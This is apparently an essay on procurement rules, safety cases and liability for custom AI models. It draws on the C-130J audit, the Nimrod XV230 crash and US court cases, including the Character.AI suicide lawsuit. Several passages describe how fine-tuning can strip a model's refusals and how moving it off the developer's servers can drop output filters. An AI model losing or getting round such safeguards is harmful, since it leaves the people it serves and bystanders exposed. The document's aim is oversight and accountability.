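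After a tip to a Pentagon hotline, the Inspector General's staff audited the programme and published their report in July 2004. Schmitz (2005), the Inspector General, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee in *Contracting for and Performance of the C-130J Aircraft*. The Air Force had claimed that the military and civilian versions shared 95 percent of their features, but it couldn't produce evidence. It also acknowledged that no civilian version existed and that Lockheed had sold none to the public. According to a website the Air Force cited, the civilian aircraft "would be a commercial derivative" of the military one. Only governments had used the C-130H. The Air Force also had no analysis showing that the modifications were minor.

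Even if the 95 percent figure had been accurate, it would have been weak evidence that the C-130J was a commercial product. The features that civilian buyers couldn't normally get included parachute delivery, defensive systems, secure radio and night-vision equipment, which account for much of the aircraft's usefulness in war. The share of an AI model that has changed is an equally poor guide to how customized it is, because a small adapter can substantially change what the model does.

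Lockheed's investment was a better argument for commercial status, because the company took a risk that the government often bears. But the investment didn't bring in civilian customers, so the aircraft hadn't been tested in any market before the Air Force bought it.

### Fifty aircraft that fell short

By January 1999, the Air Force knew that Lockheed couldn't meet the specification the company had developed for the commercial model. The Air Force agreed to a series of upgrades, but it had ordered more aircraft before Lockheed delivered the first one. By the time of the audit, it had conditionally accepted 50 aircraft for $2.6 billion, and none met the specification.

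Air Force testers found in 2000 that the C-130J was neither effective nor suitable for carrying cargo and troops. Its range and payload were inadequate, its software was immature, and it had trouble in cold weather. Its fault-diagnosis system gave too many false alarms. The testers postponed the second phase of testing, which included parachute drops, from July 2000 to November 2005.

Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport fleet, then decided mission by mission what the aircraft could safely do:

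| Decision | Missions |
|---|---|
| Released | Basic transport between airfields, assault, flights over water, medical evacuation |
| Restricted | Night-vision operations, combat search and rescue, visual formation flying, global air traffic management, dropping paratroopers and containers |
| Not released | Dropping heavy equipment, missions in hostile environments |

The commercial rules therefore didn't prevent testing, but they let the Air Force rely on Lockheed's quality system before delivery, so it discovered many of the problems after it had accepted the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Notes Faults in C-130J* reported that units with the new aircraft also had to keep flying older C-130s.

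Marvin Sambur, the Air Force's chief buyer, wrote that some of the audit's facts were accurate but that its conclusions "cannot be supported", according to the Sun Journal. He said the programme was within its cost, schedule and contract guidelines, and that Lockheed had completed or scheduled the necessary upgrades. Air Force officials added that British C-130Js were already supporting combat missions in Iraq. This reply doesn't refute the test results, because an aircraft can carry cargo well and still be unfit to drop paratroopers. In April 2005, Schmitz told the senators that the Air Force had ultimately agreed with all his office's recommendations.

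### Moving the contract across the line

The Pentagon decided in December 2004 to end the C-130J purchase early, then reversed the decision in May 2005 because of the cost of breaking the contract. The Inspector General later concluded that the Pentagon had known too little about that cost to tell which choice was cheaper.

Meanwhile, Senator John McCain and Air Force leaders had agreed to convert the contract to an ordinary negotiated one. Congress required negotiated contracts for any C-130J bought after the 2005 fiscal year. In October 2006, the Air Force converted its purchase of 39 aircraft for about $2.23 billion, a net saving of $167.7 million. The saving was $4.3 million per aircraft, which matches Air & Space Forces Magazine's calculation that the unit price fell from $66.5 million to about $62.2 million. FlightGlobal reported that another 23 aircraft stayed on commercial terms.

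The conversion also gave the government certified cost data. Trimble reports in *Moves to restructure commercial deal under way* that the data were difficult to get because some suppliers had never set up the tracking systems that government accounting requires. A developer that hasn't kept its training data and test results would have the same problem if a client or regulator later asked for them.

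### On which side a fine-tuned model would fall

The Pentagon's 2025 prototype deals with AI companies were other transaction agreements, so these rules didn't apply to them. In an ordinary federal purchase of a custom model, though, the government would have to decide whether the model was a commercial product. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the tuned model is no longer an off-the-shelf item. But it could easily still be a commercial product. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral all sell fine-tuning to businesses, which suggests that fine-tuning is a customary modification, and the rules don't limit the size of those.

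Whether a bespoke model counts as commercial depends largely on how broadly an official describes the modification. Almost every bespoke model is commercial if the modification is described simply as "fine-tuning". But ordinary businesses don't buy "training to handle classified documents", so an official who describes it that way has to decide whether the change is minor. Reduced refusals are harder to classify because Amazon also offers them to approved companies.

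| Model | Off-the-shelf? | Commercial product? |
|---|---|---|
| General model with an agency's system prompt | Probably | Yes |
| Model tuned on an agency's manuals | No | Probably, because businesses buy the same kind of work |
| Model tuned to refuse less on classified material | No | Arguable |
| Model tuned to choose military targets | No | Probably not |

The older definition would have favoured treating even the targeting model as commercial. That model could still summarise a contract for an office worker, so its nongovernmental function might be intact, and the fine-tuning would cost very little compared with the original training. Under the new wording, an official could more easily conclude that choosing targets is a significant change of function. But the official has less guidance on what counts as significant. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* quotes government advice that only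 distinguishes minor changes from major customisation.

An AI model's function should include what it refuses to do. Removing those refusals would be more than a minor change, even if the model still performed its other tasks. An agency could treat a modification as significant if the model refuses far fewer prohibited requests or becomes markedly more capable in a dangerous field. The model would need to be retested before anyone decides its commercial status, and the Air Force lacked that kind of evidence when it declared the C-130J's modifications minor.

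The rules also let an agency head treat a purchase as commercial if the product is for defence against, or recovery from, a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. An agency could therefore buy a bespoke model for defending military networks under the lighter commercial rules, no matter how much the developer had changed it. If the agency awards such a contract for more than $25 million without competition, the exemptions from cost data requirements and accounting standards no longer apply, but this restores only the financial checks.

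### Inspecting safety records as well as costs

AI policy could borrow from the C-130J case the idea of a formal decision that outsiders can check. One named official had to decide whether the aircraft was commercial, so the auditors could later ask for the evidence and show that it didn't exist. A developer could record why it considers a client's version a minor change and include refusal rates from before and after tuning. The government's right to examine cost records is also a useful model for a right to examine safety tests.

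The two rights have very different purposes, however. Certified cost data show whether the government paid too much. The Department of Defense Inspector General found in a separate audit of C-130 propeller parts that officials had poorly justified the parts' commercial status, which had exempted the seller from certifying its costs. That audit, too, was about whether the price was fair. A developer could charge a fair price for a model that helps its users hurt people, and a cost audit would find nothing wrong.

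Testing a product against the client's requirements can protect people as well as money. The restrictions on the C-130J presumably protected its crews and paratroopers, and an agency could likewise limit a custom model to translation until it passes tests for other tasks. But these tests protect outsiders only if the client's requirements cover their safety. If the client instead asks for fewer refusals, a model that refuses less meets the specification, whether or not it is safe for outsiders.

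Buyers also have reasons to keep the light treatment. During the C-130J dispute, the Air Force was trying to make half of its contract actions commercial, according to *DOD Contracting*, a 2006 review by Congress's audit office. Air Force managers had also strongly encouraged a commercial purchase of Boeing's KC-767A tanker, which the Department of Defense Inspector General (2005) called a bad deal for taxpayers. The current rewrite has a similar emphasis. In a statement from the White House budget office (OMB, 2026), Kevin Rhodes, who heads federal procurement policy, said that purchasing should be judged partly by whether agencies "can deliver capability faster". A developer that wants to avoid extra tests and an agency that wants its model quickly would both prefer to call a large change minor.

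Treating these purchases as fully custom would be an expensive solution, because a small AI company might have to rebuild its accounting system to sell a model that needs only a few hundred dollars' worth of refusal tests. The Pentagon could instead keep the company on commercial terms but require it to retest each tuned model and keep the results for inspectors. Part 12 normally bars officials from adding clauses to a commercial contract, but it allows clauses that an agency's own purchasing rules require. The Pentagon could therefore add a clause to its rules that covers every fine-tuned model it buys, and the developer would have to run the tests even if an official had called the changes minor.

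## The Nimrod aircraft and the contractor's safety case

A buyer that requires tests and records for a modified product also needs someone to read them. In the early 2000s, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) paid the manufacturer BAE Systems to prepare most of a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had changed a great deal since the 1960s. BAE left many hazards unresolved, and the MOD signed off the work anyway. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE had listed this kind of fire as a hazard but had not properly assessed it.

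### How three design changes led to a fire

The Nimrod derived from the de Havilland Comet, a jet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in 1969. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated its loss for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies design flaws from three periods:

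| Date | Change | Contribution to the fire |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from a running engine to start another | It put a very hot pipe in a bay where fuel could collect |
| About 1979 | British Aerospace, later part of BAE Systems, added an air-conditioning unit supplied through the duct | The duct was now routinely hot throughout a flight, not only during engine starts |
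| About 1989 | British Aerospace permanently fitted equipment for air-to-air refuelling | Fuel could overflow in flight |

A column from SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, explains how these changes interacted. If ground crew overfilled a tank, a relief valve released the surplus fuel onto the tarmac. In the air, the surplus blew along the outside of the aircraft, and some entered through gaps between the panels. That fuel could then reach the bay containing the hot duct and be ignited by it. Refuelling in flight also used higher flow rates and pressures, which made overflows and leaks more likely.

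The RAF first installed refuelling equipment on the Nimrod in a hurry, for the Falklands War. According to the RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War*, the MOD ordered it on April 13, 1982, and the first test flight was 17 days later. Haste can't fully explain the design, though, because British Aerospace had about seven years to reconsider it before fitting the permanent version.

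On XV230's last flight, the crew received fire and smoke warnings eleven minutes after refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The fire was in a bay that they couldn't reach and that had no system to put it out. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning.

Investigators had to leave the crash site early because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so they relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. In an email quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE said the cause "will never finally be determined". That is fair about the source of the fuel, which *The Nimrod Review* considered most likely to be an overflow and next most likely a leaking pipe coupling. But the review had no doubt that the duct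 ignited the fuel.

If the fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* therefore considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. Checking each part for faults might never have revealed the danger, because it came from how the parts worked together.

### A safety case with most of the answers missing

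Since September 2002, MOD regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the MOD team that managed the aircraft completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000 in total.

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had decided how to deal with them, and 30 percent "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the hazard of a fire caused by the hot-air duct. *The Nimrod Review* found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The MOD team approved it without reading them carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable".

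In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the customer signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. They could have corrected some of its worst errors:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
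|---|---|
| A system for detecting and suppressing fires protected the bay | The bay had no such system |
| The duct operated only during engine starts | It routinely operated throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and in other places it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2000, the fuel system leaked 3.5 times per thousand flying hours |

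The leak estimate was wrong even on a generous reading. If it applied to each coupling separately, an aircraft with 400 couplings would have

400 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0004 leaks per flying hour

or 0.4 per thousand hours. The recorded rate was almost nine times higher, although it may include some leaks from other parts of the fuel system. A mechanic who repaired these leaks would have known that one in a million was absurd.

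The false claim that the bay had a fire suppression system was probably the most harmful error. An engineer who believed it would have less reason to worry about a fire there, so in this respect the safety case was worse than no document.

### How the review divided the blame

*The Nimrod Review* criticised ten people by name or position and divided responsibility between the organisations:

| Organisation | Responsibility | Main criticisms | People criticised |
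|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Substantial | Rushed work, many errors, misleading its customer | 3 |
| The MOD's Nimrod team | Substantial | Put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't check BAE's work, misjudged the fire hazard | 3 |
| QinetiQ | A share | Never clarified its role, approved reports it hadn't read | 2 |
| The MOD's logistics leadership | Particular responsibility for the cuts and their effects | Let savings and reorganisation distract staff from safety | 2 |

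The MOD's share of the blame is important because a customer is supposed to notice when a contractor does poor work. In the review's words, the Nimrod team "outsourced its thinking". The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes the pressure on that team. The logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the Nimrod fleet. In 1998, an RAF review team warned that falling resources threatened safety standards, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

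Everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they already knew. They did not recognise the danger even when the hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured in November 2004.

The day after the review appeared, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised "unreservedly" for them, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The statement did not address the finding that BAE had deliberately concealed the unfinished work. Two weeks later, BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, told an audience that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). The group was protesting outside the event,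 so its account is not neutral. In any case, more interviews would not have changed the number of open hazards in BAE's own reports.

Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched* (2009) reports that the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for his department's part in failing to prevent the deaths.

### The duty holder and the regulator

Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) reports that the MOD accepted 80 of 84 recommendations in December 2009. Two of the resulting reforms matter most for AI. The RAF and the other services now have "duty holders", named people who are personally responsible for the risk to life from operating particular aircraft. The MOD also created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which MOD (2009) said would be in place by April 2010.

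The duty holders belong to the commands that fly the aircraft. Before the accident, much of the responsibility for airworthiness lay with the leader of the Nimrod support team, George Baber, who also had to cut costs and reorganise his department. Baber told the review that he felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility above him. The Nimrod therefore already had a named person responsible for it, but he lacked enough time and support from above, and he was too far from the crews to hear what they knew.

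The regulator sets the rules and audits compliance, but the service chiefs kept the power to decide when an aircraft may enter service. Blackburn objected in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* that responsibility under this arrangement appeared to stop with military officers, although ministers set the budgets. The budget cuts before the Nimrod accident give this objection some support.

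Later reviews suggest that the reforms were difficult to put into practice. In the External Audit Panel's update for 2011–12, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) acknowledged that it still needed to clarify how responsibilities were divided between duty holders and the organisations that support them. The MAA later found through its audits that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially when the MOD was buying new equipment. Too often, a safety case was a collection of evidence with no argument connecting it. After a 2017 seminar discussed poor wiring maintenance on the RAF's ageing Sentry aircraft, the safety consultancy Aerossurance also questioned how much had improved, though it praised the fleet's new safety staff. These reviews examined how well the system was working and can't show how many accidents it prevented.

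### When stricter duties become paperwork

The Nimrod gives opponents of stricter duties on bespoke AI models a strong example. A new regulation required a safety case, the MOD paid for one, and it made people more confident in a dangerous aircraft. A developer could respond to a similar rule by copying its general safety report, changing the client's name and charging for the work.

Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety" and listed a dozen common faults. Safety cases were too long, for example, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had never seen an aircraft wrote the safety cases in back offices, and auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the procedure, not whether their conclusions were right. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints several years earlier, so these weaknesses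 aren't limited to the military.

Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. *The Nimrod Review* concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. This judgement was made in hindsight, but BAE had already listed the fatal hazard, so someone only had to follow it up. He recommended that the armed forces write short safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft safe, but the regulator still uses the old name.

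For a bespoke model, a useful safety case could be a few pages long. The developer would explain what it had changed, describe the worst plausible failures in the client's work, give the test results for each, and list every unresolved hazard. The client should refuse delivery while a potentially catastrophic hazard remained open, unless a named official accepted that risk in writing. If the MOD had applied this rule in 2004, BAE could not have handed over H73 still open without someone noticing.

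An auditor should test some of the claims on the installed model itself. If the developer relies on an output filter to block instructions for making poisons, the auditor can ask for such instructions on the client's own system. A filter that runs on the developer's public service but not on the client's servers is much like the Nimrod's imaginary fire suppression system.

The same paperwork would be excessive for a model that only sorts insurance claims. Military Aviation Authority guidance also includes a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that organisations should worry when all their safety cases start to look the same. A regulator that demanded a full safety case for every fine-tune would probably get hundreds of nearly identical ones.

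### What carries over to tuned models

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" resembles a developer's temptation to rely on the starting model's record. Some simple statistics show why that record may not help. If a system has worked n times without a certain kind of failure, and future uses resemble past ones, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about

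p = 3/n

Suppose a general model has answered 3 million questions about drug doses without a fatal error. Its rate of fatal errors is probably below one in a million. If a hospital orders a tuned version and tests it on 3,000 questions without finding a fatal error, the tests can only rule out rates above about one in a thousand. The hospital can't add the general model's 3 million answers to its own 3,000, because the tuned version has different weights. The Nimrod's 30-year record had the same flaw, since the aircraft flew without the permanent refuelling equipment before 1989.

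Williams and colleagues suggest that a company modifying a model could show that the original safety case still holds. The Nimrod shows that this should involve checking every assumption in the original safety case against the modified model and the place where it runs.

Changes to a model can also be more dangerous together than separately. A developer might train a model to refuse less because a filter will catch the worst answers. A year later, the client might move the model to its own servers, where the filter doesn't run, and then connect it to the internet. Different people could approve each change for good reasons without noticing that nothing now stops the model from acting on a harmful request. With k changes, the number of pairs to consider is

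k(k − 1)/2

so five changes make 10 pairs and ten changes make 45. Nobody can test every combination thoroughly. The most important ones to test are those in which one change removes a protection that another depends on.

Airlines and air forces also divide responsibility differently, which is relevant to who should own the safety case. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a separate safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority explains that this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military missions vary much more, so the operator has a single safety case that covers the aircraft and its use.

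A general office assistant is closer to the airline's situation, and a custom model for choosing military targets is closer to the air force's. The commander of the unit using the targeting model would be a sensible duty holder, with the power to stop using it at any time. But the commander can't inspect the training, so a named executive at the developer should vouch for the test results and the list of unresolved hazards. Otherwise, the commander could be blamed for a weakness that only the developer knew about.

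### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can trace an aircraft's faults to physical causes. Even without most of XV230's wreckage, investigators could work out how fuel might reach the duct by studying the design and other Nimrods. Developers often can't trace a model's faults in this way, because no single weight corresponds to a pipe or a valve. Researchers have found internal features linked to refusals and misalignment, but a developer usually can't identify the training example that caused a particular bad answer. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of its behaviour and less on an explanation of how it works. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's workplace safety regulator has found that poor safety cases often deal badly with software of any kind.

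In another respect, a failed model is easier to investigate than XV230 was, because a developer can run an exact copy thousands of times and see what happens when one word of the prompt changes. It can also compare the copy with the starting model to find out whether fine-tuning introduced the fault. Both tests require the developer or client to have kept the weights, the settings and the prompt that led to the failure. A client that insists on zero data retention should therefore keep its own record of prompts for as long as it uses the model.

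## Liability for products built to a buyer's order

A supplier may have to pay for harm from an accident that happens despite a safety case, and custom work can make that more or less likely. A manufacturer that follows the buyer's design may escape claims it would face over an ordinary product. But a seller that picks a product for the buyer's stated purpose may face additional claims. Courts developed these rules for products such as helicopters, oil and steel tanks, so applying them to a bespoke model involves some guesswork.

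### The helicopter hatch

On April 27, 1983, a US Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury, which also heard a claim about a faulty repair, awarded him $725,000.

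An appeals court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four that military contractors can have a defence against such claims. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that state law can't make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
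2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

Scalia started from a law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence but protects officials' discretionary decisions. Choosing a helicopter design is one of those decisions, and a lawsuit against the manufacturer could let a jury second-guess it indirectly. The first two conditions limit the defence to features that an official considered. The third removes a reason to hide risks. Without it, a manufacturer might lose the contract by disclosing a danger but would face no liability for hiding it.

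The Court treated stock goods differently. If an officer orders helicopters by model number and they happen to have outward-opening hatches, the government hasn't made any decision about hatches that a court needs to protect. Scalia also gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so the contract doesn't excuse leaving it out.

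A custom product can therefore carry less liability than a stock one, and the supplier earns that protection partly by disclosing what it knows. This is a reasonable bargain between the supplier and the government, but the people who get hurt aren't part of it. Members of the armed forces generally can't sue the government over injuries in service, so if the manufacturer's defence succeeds, a family like Boyle's can't win damages from either. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify whether Sikorsky had met the conditions.

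In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who hadn't noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He thought the defence could cover "any made-to-order gadget" the government bought after seeing the plans, and that it would also defeat claims by bystanders. The Nimrod safety case supports his first objection, since the Ministry of Defence signed off work it hadn't read carefully.

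### Specifying what a model refuses

An official can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will refuse, and the training data may not show it either. An officer who approves 5,000 harmless training examples hasn't decided that the model may help people make poisons, even if the training has that effect. To use the *Boyle* defence when fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, a developer would probably need a specification that deals with refusals directly.

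| What the agency orders | Closest example in *Boyle* | Likely protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The general model, by its product name | Stock helicopter | None |
| A custom model with "minimal refusal rates" and no further detail | Air conditioner with only its capacity specified | Weak |
| A custom model that must answer listed kinds of question about explosives, after the agency has seen refusal rates from before and after tuning | Hatch shown in the specifications | Strongest, but only for those questions |

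The third order wouldn't protect the developer if the tuning also made the model recommend dangerous drug doses, because the agency never asked for that. The developer therefore has a selfish reason to attach full test results to the contract, since they would show which changes the agency accepted and serve as the warning that the third condition requires. A court would still have to decide whether a language model counts as military equipment and whether a model's loss of refusals is a design defect.

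Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule, which another appeals court had already adopted. Under that rule, a contractor that took a real part in the design would have a defence only if it had warned the government of the risks, disclosed any other designs it reasonably knew of, and received clear permission to go ahead. The Supreme Court rejected the rule, partly because it would discourage contractors from helping with the design.

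The rejected rule has some appeal for AI, because a developer may know a safer way to give the client what it wants, such as loosening a filter for approved users instead of retraining the weights. The client may not know this option exists. Without any change in the law, an agency could add a contract term requiring the developer to point out such options.

### A contractor that ignored its instructions

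In 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors didn't understand who was in charge of Nayeb, failed to escort him off the base after his shift, and let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb.

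Hencely sued Fluor for negligence. An appeals court blocked the case under its broad rule against such claims when a contractor takes part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the lawsuit is about. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but according to Hencely it hadn't told Fluor to leave one of them unsupervised. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner and confirmed that stock models generally get no protection.

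The three conditions for equipment stay the same, but contractors that provide services in war zones have lost a much wider protection. This matters for bespoke AI because developers often keep providing services after they deliver a model, such as hosting it, running filters or sending engineers to help. Suppose a contract requires a developer to keep an output filter running on a military medical assistant, and the developer's staff accidentally switch it off during an update. If a medic then gives a soldier a lethal dose on the model's advice, the developer can't escape a lawsuit just because it was working under military command. It would have a much better defence if the military had ordered it to switch the filter off.

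In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito expected Fluor to blame the military, which had cleared Nayeb to work on the base despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban. A court would then have to examine military decisions and perhaps sensitive documents. This would be harder with a custom model for choosing targets, because the most important evidence would be classified prompts and intelligence reports.

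The majority answered that Congress can pass a law to protect contractors, as it did for those that carried out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists several options, including a law that restores the wider protection and one that covers only contractors following specific government commands. The second option would suit AI better, because it would encourage developers to get risky instructions in writing. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to rethink how they handle risk and pricing. Hencely still has to prove his case in the lower courts.

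### Oil for one sawmill

A private company that buys a custom product has different protections. American sales law adds implied warranties to many sales, which are promises that bind the seller even if it never states them. The warranty of merchantability is a general promise that goods are fit for their ordinary uses. Corman, in *Implied Sales Warranty of Fitness For Particular Purpose*, traces it to an English judge, Lord Ellenborough, in 1815. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose developed later. It applies if the seller has reason to know the buyer's purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's skill or judgement to choose or supply suitable goods.

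*Lewis v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in 1971, shows the difference between the two warranties. Paul Lewis was converting his Arkansas sawmill to hydraulic machinery. He asked Frank Rowe, the local Mobil dealer, for the proper fluid and told him only what type of pump he had. Rowe didn't know what the machine needed, so he passed the question on within Mobil and then supplied Ambrex 810, a mineral oil without additives.

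Within days, the oil changed colour, foamed and overheated. The whole system broke down after about six months, and Lewis then needed six new pumps in two years. He repeatedly asked Rowe to make sure the oil was right. In May 1967, a Mobil representative visited the mill for the first time and recommended an oil with an anti-foaming additive. The machinery then worked properly until the trial, about two and a half years later.

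A jury awarded Lewis $89,250. Mobil argued on appeal that he hadn't asked for an oil with additives or told it enough to know he needed one. The court replied that Lewis had made clear what the oil was for and that he was relying on Mobil to choose it. If Mobil needed more information, it had to get it before recommending an oil. The court didn't have to decide whether Ambrex 810 was unfit for hydraulic systems in general, because it was unfit for Lewis's. It rejected Lewis's claim for profits he had lost after he switched to the right oil.

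A developer of bespoke models could easily end up in Mobil's position. Suppose a hospital asks for a model that answers nurses' questions about drug doses and leaves the training method to the developer. If the model gives dangerous answers about children's doses, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the model writes letters well or passes a general test for harmful content. It also can't object that the hospital never mentioned children, since that was an obvious question to ask.

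However, the seller can exclude this warranty in the contract. A client that supplies its own data, grader and instructions may struggle to show that it relied on the developer's judgement. The warranty applies to sales of goods, but a court might treat access to a hosted model as a service. Even where the warranty applies, it mainly protects the hospital that bought the model, so an injured patient may need a different kind of claim.

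### A tank built to the buyer's design

Gerardo Zaza worked at a Maxwell House coffee factory in New Jersey. In January 1990, he was trying to clear a blockage in a tank that cooled red-hot carbon when the contents overflowed and burned 21 percent of his body. The plans for the system included safety devices, namely a shut-off valve, an alarm for high fluid levels and an overflow pipe, but none was in operation. The valve was at the factory when the installers put in the tank, but Maxwell House chose not to fit it, and the company ignored an engineer who pointed out the missing devices.

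Zaza sued several companies, including International Sheet Metal, a family business with 15 employees that had built the tank for $7,400. He argued that it was strictly liable, meaning that he could win by showing that the tank was defective, without separately proving that the company had been careless. In *Zaza v. Marquess and Nell*, a ruling published by Justia (1996), New Jersey's highest court decided in the company's favour. A firm that builds a component to the buyer's design isn't strictly liable for the buyer's failure to add safety devices, as long as

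- the component isn't dangerous until the buyer builds it into a larger system,
- the specifications aren't so obviously dangerous that it would be unreasonable to follow them, and
- the firm wasn't substantially involved in designing the finished system.

The court described the product as a sheet metal tank with holes in it. International couldn't have fitted the devices in its workshop, because the valve belonged in a different part of the system and the overflow pipe could go in only after the tank was in place. It also had no reason to expect Maxwell House to leave out devices that were in its own plans.

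The judges contrasted this with *Michalko v. Cooke Color and Chemical Corp* (1982), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case in which a contractor rebuilt part of a machine to the owner's specifications. The contractor knew the plans included no safety devices and that the owner was unlikely to add any. The New Jersey court ruled that a rebuilt machine is defective if the rebuilder could feasibly have added a safety device but didn't.

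Many courts elsewhere consider feasibility, trade custom and the companies' relative expertise. By those standards, the developer of a bespoke model should usually retest whether it refuses harmful requests, while the client should restrict access to the model on the client's own servers. The developer can't restrict that access from outside, just as International couldn't install a valve in Maxwell House's factory.

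Three of the seven New Jersey judges thought that a jury could find it foreseeable that an owner would leave out safety devices, and that International could have put a warning on the tank. The majority replied that a small supplier would then have to investigate complicated systems that experts had designed. That is a fair point about a sheet metal workshop, but an AI developer often knows more than its client about how safeguards fail. If a tuned model is safe only with an output filter, the developer should say so prominently in the documentation, because the technicians who install the model may not be the people who ordered it.

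### Suppliers that help build the final product

A component supplier faces more liability when it helps integrate the component into the finished product. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on a similar model.

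In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the claim against Google to continue. Under Florida law, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

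Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised cloud computing. The court, which had to accept her allegations as true at this stage, decided that they described substantial participation. Alleging only that the app used technology similar to research Google had made public wouldn't have been enough. The court also cited an earlier case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration wasn't enough either, because most components are designed to fit into a finished product.

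Training a model on a client's data is much like designing seats for one car. A developer that also writes the system prompt, sets the filters and connects the model to a hospital's patient records does much more to integrate it. Even a developer that does none of this extra work could be liable in the first way if its training removed the model's refusals, because the model itself might be defective.

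Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so carelessness isn't enough. She pointed to warnings from Google's own employees about the dangers of its earlier model. The judge also noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas Twitter, which won its Supreme Court case in 2023, had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else. Custom work can help a supplier's defence under *Boyle*, but here it strengthened the case against Google.

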